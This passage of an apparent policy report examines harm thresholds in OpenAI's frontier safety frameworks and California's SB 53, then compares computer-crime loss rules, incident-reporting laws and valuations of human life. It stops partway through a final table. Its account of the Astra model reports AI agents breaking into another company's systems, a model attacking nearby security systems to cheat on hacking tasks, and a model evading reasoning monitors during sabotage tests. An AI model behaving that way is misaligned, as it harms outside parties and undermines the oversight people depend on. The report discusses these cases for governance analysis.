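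OpenAI then runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it has picked in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. Slower studies by experts can follow. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's top leadership decides. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

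### How OpenAI judged Astra

In August 2026 a model reached the top of this scale for the first time. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal testing, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and kept testing the model.

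OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score is weak evidence of how well it can exploit unknown flaws, and OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training (contamination). So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown (zero-day) flaws that it had not been asked to find.

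Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

This was probably the right decision, but the scores did not require it. The threshold requires flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, and the published examples come from browsers and one operating system. A company in a hurry could have argued that two kinds of software aren't many, or that a browser isn't a critical system in the way a power grid's controls are. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of its methods that some tests of this sort can help show that a model is below a threshold but cannot establish that it is above one.

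The delay between suspicion and decision mattered because OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" if a model is Critical, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After its agents broke into Hugging Face (an incident that did not involve Astra), OpenAI paused only some training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

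Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on September 1, OpenAI already had its new safeguards in place. But if it began when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level, OpenAI continued some development that the rule seems to forbid. The second reading is safer, since a developer will usually suspect that a model is dangerous well before it has proof. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this point, but on August 18 it still described the revision as future work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

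Finally, OpenAI had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Under the framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and staff must set a measure and a passing level for each one. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for Sol. The company didn't say what rate it had required. Because Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of these requests, OpenAI added automated filters and limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers.

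OpenAI also had to consider attacks that no user had asked for. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation to see whether they would cheat by attacking nearby security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. One of the remaining safeguards is a set of monitors that read the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

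None of these announcements includes an estimate of how many people Astra might kill or how much damage it might do. The harm threshold had been used years earlier to decide that cyberattacks were worth tracking, and later decisions were based on judgements about abilities and safeguards.

### A second definition for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework adds another harm threshold by defining systemic risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and also covers practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

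OpenAI's figures come from California's SB 53, but the law counts people killed or seriously injured, while OpenAI's version mentions only deaths. A gas attack that killed five people and blinded 200 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI would probably still have to plan for such an attack, because its definition introduces the figures with "including" and it promises in the same document to manage catastrophic risks as the statute defines them. But an employee who relied on the number alone would wrongly conclude that the attack didn't qualify. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does count grave injuries, but its threshold is in the thousands.

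If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the money figure in the Preparedness Framework is 200 times the one in the Frontier Governance Framework, the document for regulators. Yet the top two of the three cyber tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and so do the top two tiers for biological weapons. One would expect the lower money figure to come with lower capability thresholds, because a model could presumably help cause a $1 billion loss with less capability than a $200 billion loss would require.

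OpenAI could fairly reply that its tests are too coarse to separate a model that could help do $1 billion of damage from one that could help do $200 billion. An attack's cost depends heavily on whom it hits and how quickly they recover, and a hacking test measures neither. This seems largely right, but it also means that the dollar figure mostly indicates how grave a harm OpenAI has in mind, and that in practice the company classifies models by its descriptions of abilities.

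The choice of standard could matter more when OpenAI judges its safeguards. Suppose its monitors reliably catch large, coordinated hacking campaigns but miss a small gang that uses the model to wreck one payroll company, at a cost of $2 billion. The safeguards might sufficiently minimize severe harm as the Preparedness Framework defines it but still leave an unacceptable risk by California's measure. In its posts about Astra, OpenAI justifies the release under the Preparedness Framework and doesn't discuss California's lower figure.

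The regulators' definition is stricter in some ways, but the Preparedness Framework counts economic damage of any kind and has no single-incident rule. If criminals used a model to launch 1,000 unrelated attacks costing $300 million each, the total of $300 billion would count as severe harm under the framework, but no single attack would reach the regulators' $1 billion threshold. The framework's High cyber threshold addresses a similar danger, which OpenAI describes as a growing volume of existing kinds of attack, and a definition that considers each incident separately is poorly suited to it.

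SB 53 allows the state to fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The Frontier Governance Framework rules out deploying a model with too much remaining risk but, unlike the Preparedness Framework, does not explicitly require OpenAI to halt development. The stronger promise, to halt development, therefore seems to be voluntary, although the two documents refer to each other and a court might read them together.

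### Dropping persuasion

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or behavior on a dangerous scale. Version 2 removed it in April 2025. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle the problem through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

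Its reason was that persuasion did not fit the criteria for tracking, including the definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need solutions across society. It didn't say which criterion persuasion had failed. The definition is an obvious obstacle because it measures harm in deaths and dollars, and a flood of fake messages could swing an election without killing anyone or causing a loss that anyone can put in dollars. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable is another obstacle, because propaganda may take years to wear down public trust.

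OpenAI's position has some merit. A test before release can show that a model writes persuasive messages, but not whether anyone will spread them or the audience will believe them. Watching for influence campaigns after release may well work better. But under the framework, persuasion can no longer delay a release, however persuasive a model becomes.

A year later, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework brought the danger back as "harmful manipulation", because the European code treats it as a systemic risk. The category covers election interference and influence operations. Unlike the other three categories, it has no tiers of ability and sets no threshold. The framework calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may be the best remedy.

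In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

### What other companies count

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used figures like OpenAI's. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and counted only harms that the model directly caused and that would not otherwise have happened. Version 3.0 has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic covers them in a separate compliance framework that it published for SB 53 in December 2025. At both companies, a document written for regulators includes a danger for which the voluntary policy sets no threshold.

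xAI's framework of August 2025 was closer to the legislation of that year, with more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Others avoided numbers. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to additional expected harm at a "severe" scale, which brings in probability as well as size but quantifies neither. The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 also relied on words such as "catastrophic" and "severe". OpenAI credits Meta's document with helping to shape its five criteria for tracking a danger, so a framework with no casualty figure influenced one that has a very large figure.

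Leaving out the number matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI's numbers have little effect on its capability thresholds. But without a number, a company can decide what "severe" means after it has seen the test results. If the company has published a figure, outsiders can at least object that its plan should cover a plausible accident that kills 5,000 people.

Choosing a baseline is another difficulty. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed. But its safeguard requirements have no fixed baseline, and OpenAI may relax them if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and it must stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI itself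 decides whether it has met them.

In 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best earned 35% of the available marks and the worst 8%. Companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, and OpenAI did not quantify the probability of any of its specific risks.

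A low score on such a scale partly reflects the state of the science, since AI developers lack the failure records that aviation has. The score also measures what companies write down, which may differ from what they do. The criticism about probability is harder to dismiss. OpenAI now says that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, yet its published tiers describe only what a model can do. If the company has those estimates, publishing even wide ranges would help outsiders tell whether a risk it accepted was closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

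## Loss thresholds in computer-crime and cyber-incident law

SB 53 sets a threshold of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss but doesn't list which costs count toward it. Lawmakers and courts faced this problem with computer crime decades ago, because a hacker often damages nothing physical but leaves the victim with clean-up costs. They have also had to decide over what period to count losses, when to add incidents together, and how to treat harms that have no price.

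### The $5,000 rule

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It sets a threshold of $5,000 in losses to one or more persons during any one-year period. Damaging a computer can be a crime below that threshold, but reaching it raises the maximum penalty. A first offender who intentionally causes damage faces up to one year in prison if the loss is $4,999 and nothing else makes the offense worse, but up to ten years if the loss is $5,000. For an intruder who causes damage recklessly, the maximum rises from one year to five.

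Five other kinds of harm have the same effect with no minimum dollar loss. They are actual or potential interference with a person's medical care, physical injury to anyone, a threat to public health or safety, damage to a government computer used for justice, defense or national security, and damage to ten or more computers within a year. An intrusion that delays one patient's treatment qualifies even if the repairs cost $200. SB 53 also treats money and physical harm as alternatives, but it requires more than 50 casualties, while the CFAA requires only one.

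A private victim suing under the CFAA must show the $5,000 loss or one of the other harms, except damage to ten computers. If the victim relies on the $5,000 loss alone, the court can award only economic damages.

Losses can be added together to reach the $5,000 threshold only if they occur within one year. An intruder who costs a company $3,000 in March and another $3,000 in November has passed the threshold, but wouldn't have if the second intrusion had come 15 months after the first. Prosecutors can also add up losses from a related course of conduct that affects several computers, but private victims can't. If a hacker does $700 of damage to one computer at each of eight shops in a single campaign, the government can count $5,600 in losses, while no shop can sue on the basis of its losses.

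### Which costs count

Under the CFAA, "damage" means that data, software or a computer system has been corrupted or made less available, regardless of the cost. "Loss" means any reasonable cost to any victim, including the cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system to its earlier condition. Lost revenue and other consequential costs count only if they result from an interruption of service.

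Counting staff time can determine whether a case reaches the $5,000 threshold. For example, a former employee of an accounting firm logs in with an old password and deletes client files. The firm pays a consultant $2,600 to find out what happened and $400 for recovery software. Two salaried employees then spend 30 hours each rebuilding the files. At $45 an hour, their time would raise the total from $3,000 to $5,700.

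| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Consultant | $2,600 |
| Recovery software | $400 |
| Total without staff time | $3,000 |
| 60 hours of staff time at $45 | $2,700 |
| Total with staff time | $5,700 |

The two employees' pay for those hours seems to count as loss, though the former employee could argue that the firm would have paid it anyway. The two weren't doing their normal work during that time, and it would be odd if the firm could meet the threshold only by hiring contractors for the same job. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), a federal appeals court counted the time of salaried staff for much the same reason. Congress added the present definition of loss a year later, and "any reasonable cost" seems broad enough to include staff time. The word "reasonable" also helps courts guard against victims who inflate their hours.

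If the former employee had copied the client list instead, and a rival had used it to take $50,000 of business, the firm would probably have a much weaker case. It could count the cost of investigating, but probably not the lost business, which didn't come from an interruption of service.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) supports this narrow reading. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a license-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. It observed that the definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms", such as corrupted files, and fit poorly with the misuse of information that an employee may lawfully see. The case wasn't about calculating loss, so this remark doesn't settle which costs count, but it makes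 it harder to argue for including the commercial value of stolen secrets.

Even a $5,000 loss can be hard to prove. Ryanair sued Booking.com for "screen-scraping", or automatically copying information from the airline's website, and in July 2024 a jury found a loss of exactly $5,000. McCarthy, in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, thinks a confusing jury instruction led to this suspiciously round figure. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved at least $5,000 of loss "attributable to Booking.com", according to Irish Legal News' *Judge overturns Ryanair's US court win against Booking.com*. An airline of Ryanair's size surely spends far more than $5,000 on protecting its website, but it had to connect that spending to Booking.com's conduct.

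On appeal, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that one interpretation of the statute would harm data journalists. If any trivial expense were enough to bring a lawsuit, companies could more easily threaten reporters who copy public web pages.

### From losses to months in prison

After a conviction, the size of the loss also affects the sentence. Federal judges consult the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), though they don't have to follow it. The manual assigns each offense a level and adds levels for aggravating facts. A table then converts the final level and the offender's criminal record into a range of months.

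The U.S. Sentencing Commission has revised the loss figures for inflation, effective November 1, 2026. Under the old figures, a loss of more than $6,500 added two levels, and a loss of more than $550 million added the maximum of 30. Under the new ones, the lowest increase starts above $9,000 and the highest above $750 million, according to the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026).

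A first offender convicted of intentionally damaging a computer normally starts at offense level 6 and gets four more levels for that type of offense. If the loss is $8,000, the old loss table adds two levels, for a total of 12, while the new one adds none, leaving the total at 10. Assuming no other adjustments, the recommended range in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) falls from 10–16 months to 6–12 months.

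The loss table has 16 tiers, so an extra dollar can move an offender up by at most two levels, a much smaller jump than in a law with only one threshold. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is above the start of the highest tier, so the guidelines add the same 30 levels for a loss of $1 billion as for one of $100 billion. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the Commission considered removing half of the tiers but didn't adopt the proposal. Having fewer tiers would reduce arguments over the exact loss but increase the penalty for crossing each threshold.

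In explaining the inflation adjustment, the U.S. Sentencing Commission noted that $1.00 in 2014 was worth $1.36 in 2025. A $10,000 theft is therefore somewhat less serious today than it was then. The Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment* estimates that 1,680 people sentenced in fiscal year 2024, for all kinds of economic crime, would have received lower sentences under the new figures. Congress has not adjusted the CFAA's own threshold, which has been $5,000 since 1996 and is now worth about half as much.

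The guidelines measure loss more broadly than the CFAA does. A judge uses the actual loss or the loss the offender intended, whichever is greater, and intended loss includes harm that was never likely to happen. A hacker who tries to destroy $2 million of data and is stopped after destroying $10,000 worth can get a sentence based on $2 million. The CFAA has a similar rule for attempts, which counts the harm the offense would have caused if completed. SB 53 has no equivalent, so it is unclear how the law would treat a failed attack.

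Actual loss in a hacking case includes every reasonable cost of response and recovery, even if the hacker couldn't have foreseen it. It excludes interest, penalties, and the victim's costs of helping prosecutors. The judge needs only to make a reasonable estimate of the loss.

Emotional distress and damage to reputation don't count as loss either, because they are hard to measure in money. For some other harms, the guidelines add levels directly. If a hacker substantially disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power or water system, the judge adds six levels and then raises the total to 24 if it is still lower. A hacker starting at level 6 would have to cause a loss of more than $5 million to reach level 24 through the loss table alone. In effect, the Commission has treated a serious disruption as equivalent to at least that much loss, though it probably didn't think of it that way.

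### When a company must report

Cyber-incident reporting rules resemble SB 53's reporting duty more than criminal law does, because when an incident crosses their thresholds, the company mainly has to notify the authorities. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires many organizations to report "significant" incidents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines the term for digital businesses such as cloud providers, data centers, search engines and social networks.

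An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the company a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The 5% threshold applies only to companies with a turnover below €10 million. A company with a turnover of €2 million, for example, must report a loss above €100,000, since a loss of that size could threaten its survival. For a large cloud provider, the threshold is €500,000.

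Regardless of financial loss, a company must report an incident that has caused or could cause one person's death or considerable damage to one person's health. It must also report theft of trade secrets and any break-in that seems malicious and could cause severe disruption. Some tests are specific to an industry. For example, a cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

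The costs that the regulation lists as financial loss include overtime, extra staff, replacement equipment, lost revenue, compensation to customers, lawyers and forensic experts. Companies must leave out fines, insurance premiums, routine maintenance and improvements made after the incident. The list is more detailed than the CFAA's but still leaves some doubt about whether the hours of the accounting firm's two employees count. Because staff costs count but day-to-day running costs don't, the hours would clearly qualify if the employees had worked overtime, and less clearly if they had put other work aside.

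A company must treat two or more incidents as one significant incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the financial threshold. Three brief outages from the same faulty update, each costing a large company €200,000, would be reportable. The Commission reasons that repeated failures can be a sign of weakness in how a company manages its security, even if none of them is serious by itself.

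Banks, insurers and other financial firms have their own EU rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must report an incident as "major" if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that could lead to data losses or meets at least two of several criteria. One criterion is costs and losses above €100,000. Others include the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and its geographic spread. A payment failure that costs a bank €150,000 might therefore not be reportable if it ends quickly and affects few customers.

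China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, sort incidents into four grades. An incident normally falls in the second-lowest grade if it causes a direct economic loss of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or leaks the personal data of at least one million people. The thresholds for the top grade are 100 million yuan and 100 million people. Operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident in any of the top three grades within an hour.

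Dividing the money by the number of people gives five yuan per person in the lower of these grades and one yuan per person in the top one. The drafters probably chose round numbers that seemed about equally alarming, and are unlikely to have thought a person's data was worth less in a larger leak. Such numbers are a reasonable way to sort incidents for an emergency response but a poor guide to what each harm is worth.

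### Laws that name the harm but no sum

British law makes it an offense to cause serious damage, or a significant risk of it, through an unauthorized act on a computer. Parliament added this offense to the Computer Misuse Act in 2015. The offense covers damage to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or its national security, and has no monetary threshold. Human welfare includes life and health, as well as supplies of food, water, energy and money. The offender must have intended serious damage or been reckless about it. The maximum sentence is normally 14 years, but life in prison for the gravest cases involving deaths, injuries or national security.

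If a hacker cuts off a town's water for two days, a British jury can consider how serious that was even if nobody falls ill and the repairs are cheap. Under SB 53, the same attack by an unsupervised model wouldn't reach the harm threshold. The British approach covers more kinds of harm, but nobody can be sure in advance what a jury will consider serious enough. That uncertainty may matter less in criminal law than in reporting rules, because a company deciding whether it has to file a report has a better claim to a clear rule than a saboteur does.

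American securities law leaves companies with a similar uncertainty. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company has four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would be likely to consider it important. The test adjusts to the company's size, since a $20 million loss could ruin one firm and barely affect another. But because the test is meant to protect investors, a breach that badly hurts a few hundred customers might not be material if it has little effect on the business.

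Congress also avoided a dollar threshold in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, which provides for reports within 72 hours. In April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed rules that relied on effects such as a substantial loss of data confidentiality, a serious impact on the safety of operations, or an inability to provide goods and services. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline for completing the rules.

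### Terrorism insurance and the official certificate

The US terrorism insurance program combines monetary thresholds with a decision by a government official. Congress created it after the September 11, 2001 attacks to share very large losses with private insurers. The program covers an event only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism, and the Secretary can do so only if property and casualty insurance losses exceed $5 million. Federal payments require total losses above a second threshold, currently $200 million, so an attack with $150 million of insured losses could be certified without qualifying for federal payments.

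The program will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. A bill that the House took up on June 29, 2026 would extend it to 2034 and raise the certification minimum to $10 million for events from 2029, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Representative Mike Flood, who introduced the bill, said the increase would keep the threshold in line with inflation. He also said that the program had never had a claim, so nobody knows how well certification would work.

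Cyberattacks might fail the other conditions for certification however much they cost. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* summarizes a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programs for Congress. An act of terrorism must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and its purpose must be to coerce the population or influence the government. The rules also restrict where the damage occurs, which is hard to apply to a computer network. If a criminal gang did $5 billion of damage purely to collect a ransom, the loss would be a thousand times the monetary threshold, but the attack would probably fail the test of purpose. The office suggested that if Congress wants to insure against cyberterrorism, it may need a separate program with clearer criteria.

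The bill would also set deadlines for the Treasury. Hermann describes the first as 30 days after the event, but under the bill's text the 30 days begin only when the Treasury starts its review. It would then have to publish a notice and normally decide within another 90 days. If it lacked information, it could take up to a year from the date of the damage. An event the Secretary hadn't certified by the deadline could no longer qualify.

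These deadlines could create a problem with cyberattacks, because investigators may need many months to find out who was responsible and why. The bill does not force the Treasury to begin a review, so a cautious official might delay it to avoid running out of time. Insurers would then get little of the certainty that the deadlines are meant to provide.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also depend on an official's finding. In insurance, a slow decision mainly delays payment, but a slow decision about a dangerous model could allow the harm to happen.

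### What AI laws could borrow

The easiest improvement would be to list the costs that count. A model's attack on a hospital chain might cause $1.5 billion in costs, of which $300 million is for ruined equipment and data and the rest is for overtime, consultants and canceled operations. The whole sum would count under a definition like the CFAA's. Under SB 53, only the $300 million is clearly damage to or loss of property, so a developer could argue that the attack was well below the $1 billion threshold.

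NIS2's rule on repeated incidents would also suit AI. Thousands of customers may use copies of the same model, so one flaw can cause many accidents. SB 53's single-incident rule counts these accidents separately. Legislators could instead combine all the harm a flaw causes within six months or a year. They would have to extend the NIS2 rule to deaths and injuries, since it combines only financial losses.

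Relative thresholds are harder to transfer to AI law. NIS2 compares a company's loss with its own turnover, which makes sense because the company bears the loss. An AI developer's turnover is a poor measure of how badly other people have been hurt. A better test would consider the victims' circumstances, as the sentencing guidelines do when they add levels for "substantial financial hardship" such as bankruptcy. A $2 million loss that closes 30 small businesses is arguably worse than the same loss to one bank.

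California's $1 billion threshold is 200,000 times the CFAA's $5,000. Much of that gap is reasonable, since the first figure is meant to describe a catastrophe and the second to separate felonies from lesser crimes. A large gap is harder to justify for reporting. Under NIS2, a cloud provider must report a loss of just over €500,000, while SB 53's reporting category for catastrophes that have already happened appears to require a loss about 2,000 times larger. The lower threshold will give European authorities more minor reports to read, but they can ignore the ones that turn out to be unimportant.

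A hacked company can work out its own losses, but an AI developer may know very little about the losses of people harmed by its model. The developer's duty to report should therefore depend partly on events it can observe, such as its model breaking into somebody else's computers. NIS2 already takes a similar approach, requiring reports of malicious access that could cause severe disruption, whether or not it has caused any losses yet.

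A low threshold wouldn't make the CFAA a substitute for such a rule. Hugging Face almost certainly spent more than $5,000 responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But the CFAA's provisions on break-ins apply to people who intentionally access a computer, and OpenAI apparently didn't intend its agents to attack another company. The CFAA also bars lawsuits over negligent software design, so a victim who blamed careless design would probably have to rely on another law.

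## Converting deaths and injuries into money

SB 53 lists more than 50 casualties alongside more than $1 billion in damage, which suggests that the two are about equally bad. Checking this requires a dollar value for a death. US agencies have for decades used such a value, called the value of a statistical life (VSL), to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,300 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL for this group is $13 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stresses in its guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* that the VSL is not the price of a certain death. It once proposed dropping the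 term because it can suggest paying to avoid certain death.

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a 2025 base year, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central figure of $14.1 million, and Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

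The British figure is much lower than the American one, even when doubled for inflation. In 2002, a transport minister told Parliament that his department valued each death prevented on the roads at £1.14 million in 2000 prices, or about $1.7 million at the time (Hansard 2002). Part of the gap arises because Britain relied on surveys, while the US Department of Transportation relies on wages.

### Wages and surveys

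In a wage study, economists compare the pay of similar workers in jobs with different death rates. If a job with one extra death a year per 10,000 workers pays $1,400 more, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14 million. The method's great advantage is that it uses wages people are actually paid. But the estimate is reliable only if workers know the risk and have other jobs to choose from. Dangerous jobs are also often dirty or far from home, so some of the extra pay may compensate for those drawbacks instead.

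Surveys ask people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk. They can cover risks that wage data don't, such as cancer from pollution or dangers to children. But respondents don't actually spend the money, and many find it hard to treat a 1-in-10,000 risk as ten times worse than a 1-in-100,000 risk.

The estimates vary widely. The EPA's standard figure is based on 26 studies, 21 of them about wages. According to EPA guidelines (2021), the average is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars (over $11 million in 2025 prices), with a standard deviation of $4.7 million, and one wage study produced an estimate of $19.8 million. In a later edition, the EPA (2024) acknowledges that the studies are dated and may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income".

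Another agency recently dropped a policy because the survey evidence behind it was thin. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to show, as a secondary calculation, what its rules would be worth if a child's VSL were twice an adult's, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission pointed out that the doubling relied on only four surveys, of groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value of a life would halve on the day a person turned 18. It also cited a median of about $7 million from American market studies. That figure comes from a 2003 review and would be roughly $13 million today, so the gap between it and $26 million is smaller than it looks.

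### What the EPA changed in 2026

In its economic analysis of the January 2026 emission standards for gas turbines, the EPA (2026) said it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing ozone and fine particles. Reductions in these pollutants had accounted for most of the health benefits in its air rules. The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, especially when it applied one national average benefit to every ton of pollution. It said it would continue to count emissions but would not put a dollar value on their effects until it trusted its models enough to do so.

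The EPA's guide, updated on January 26, still recommended valuing a human life at $7.4 million, so the New York Times's report that the agency had valued it at zero dollars is wrong as a description of policy. The change also didn't rewrite the law. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) that Congress generally told the EPA to set air standards without weighing costs against the money value of health. Presidents added that comparison by executive order, and courts don't enforce it.

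The headline more accurately describes what a reader of the analysis now sees. The turbine analysis gives net savings of $34 million to $87 million over eight years (at a 3% discount rate) next to a table of nitrogen oxides in tons. It describes the illnesses that the pollution causes but doesn't estimate the number of deaths or their dollar value, so someone adding up the dollar columns will in effect count the deaths as zero.

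In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute, reject the EPA's reasons, noting that uncertainty has always been part of such analyses. The EPA was right that a single number can mislead, but giving low and high estimates, as Kearsley does, is a simple remedy. The institute's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that the finished and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant standards will cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power-plant rollback alone, it values the lost health benefits at more than twice the EPA's estimate of the savings.

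The episode offers an argument for counting casualties separately in a harm threshold, so that they count whether or not officials are willing to put a dollar value on them. If SB 53 had only a money threshold and left officials to convert deaths into dollars, a change in their method could stop deaths from counting toward the threshold without a vote by the legislature.

### Injuries as fractions of a death

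The Department of Transportation also needs a price for injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Its truck and bus regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), explains the method in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). The FMCSA rates each injury on a six-level medical scale and values each level at a fixed fraction of the value of a statistical life (VSL). The dollar column below applies those fractions to a VSL of $14.2 million.

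| Injury level | Fraction of a VSL | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million |

The fractions cover only the loss of health and enjoyment. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work, legal costs and similar expenses separately.

The evidence behind such fractions is decades old. PIRE, a research institute that has long estimated injury losses for the US highway safety agency, traces its ratings to a 1983 panel of medical experts who predicted the outcomes of injuries. The panel dealt mainly with the fairly severe physical injuries that car crashes cause. It is much less clear how well the ratings fit nerve-gas exposure or the after-effects of an infection, which matter more in AI law.

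Official definitions of "serious" injury also differ. On the six-level medical scale, "serious" is the third level, and many broken arms would be only "moderate." But the national definition that the Federal Highway Administration uses for police crash reports counts a broken arm or leg as serious. SB 53 doesn't define the term. If a court borrowed the police definition, 51 broken arms could count as a catastrophe, with a total value of about $34 million.

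### Counting years instead of people

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the same for a death at 85 as for a death at 5. Health economists often count years of life instead. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. By Kearsley's figures, an average American aged 40 can expect another 40.7 years but only 33.6 QALYs, because most people are not in full health. Dividing the VSL by the expected QALYs, with later years discounted at 3% a year, gives about $726,000 per QALY. A 7% discount rate gives $1.2 million, so the choice of rate can change the value of a healthy year by about two-thirds.

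Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure lost health by adding the years lost to early death to the years lived with a disability. Each year lived with a disability is weighted by severity, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a gas attack kills one person who had 40 years left and damages another's lungs, reducing that person's health by a quarter for their remaining 40 years. The death adds 40 DALYs and the injury adds 10, for a total of 50.

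If both victims would otherwise have been in perfect health, the attack also causes a loss of 50 QALYs. In practice the two measures give different results. Researchers usually derive QALY weights from what people would give up to avoid a condition, and DALY weights largely from asking which of two people is healthier. When calculating DALYs, they also tend to count the years lost to an early death against a long standard lifespan, regardless of how long the victim would likely have lived.

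SB 53 treats 51 deaths at a nursing home the same as 51 deaths at a kindergarten, although the first might mean roughly 300 lost years of life and the second roughly 3,800. American officials have reason to prefer equal treatment. The EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, and the public outcry was strong enough that agencies have avoided the idea since.

### Dollars per casualty

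Dividing a rule's money threshold by its casualty threshold gives an implied value per casualty to compare with the VSL. The older laws in the last two rows also have both thresholds.

| Text | People | Money | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
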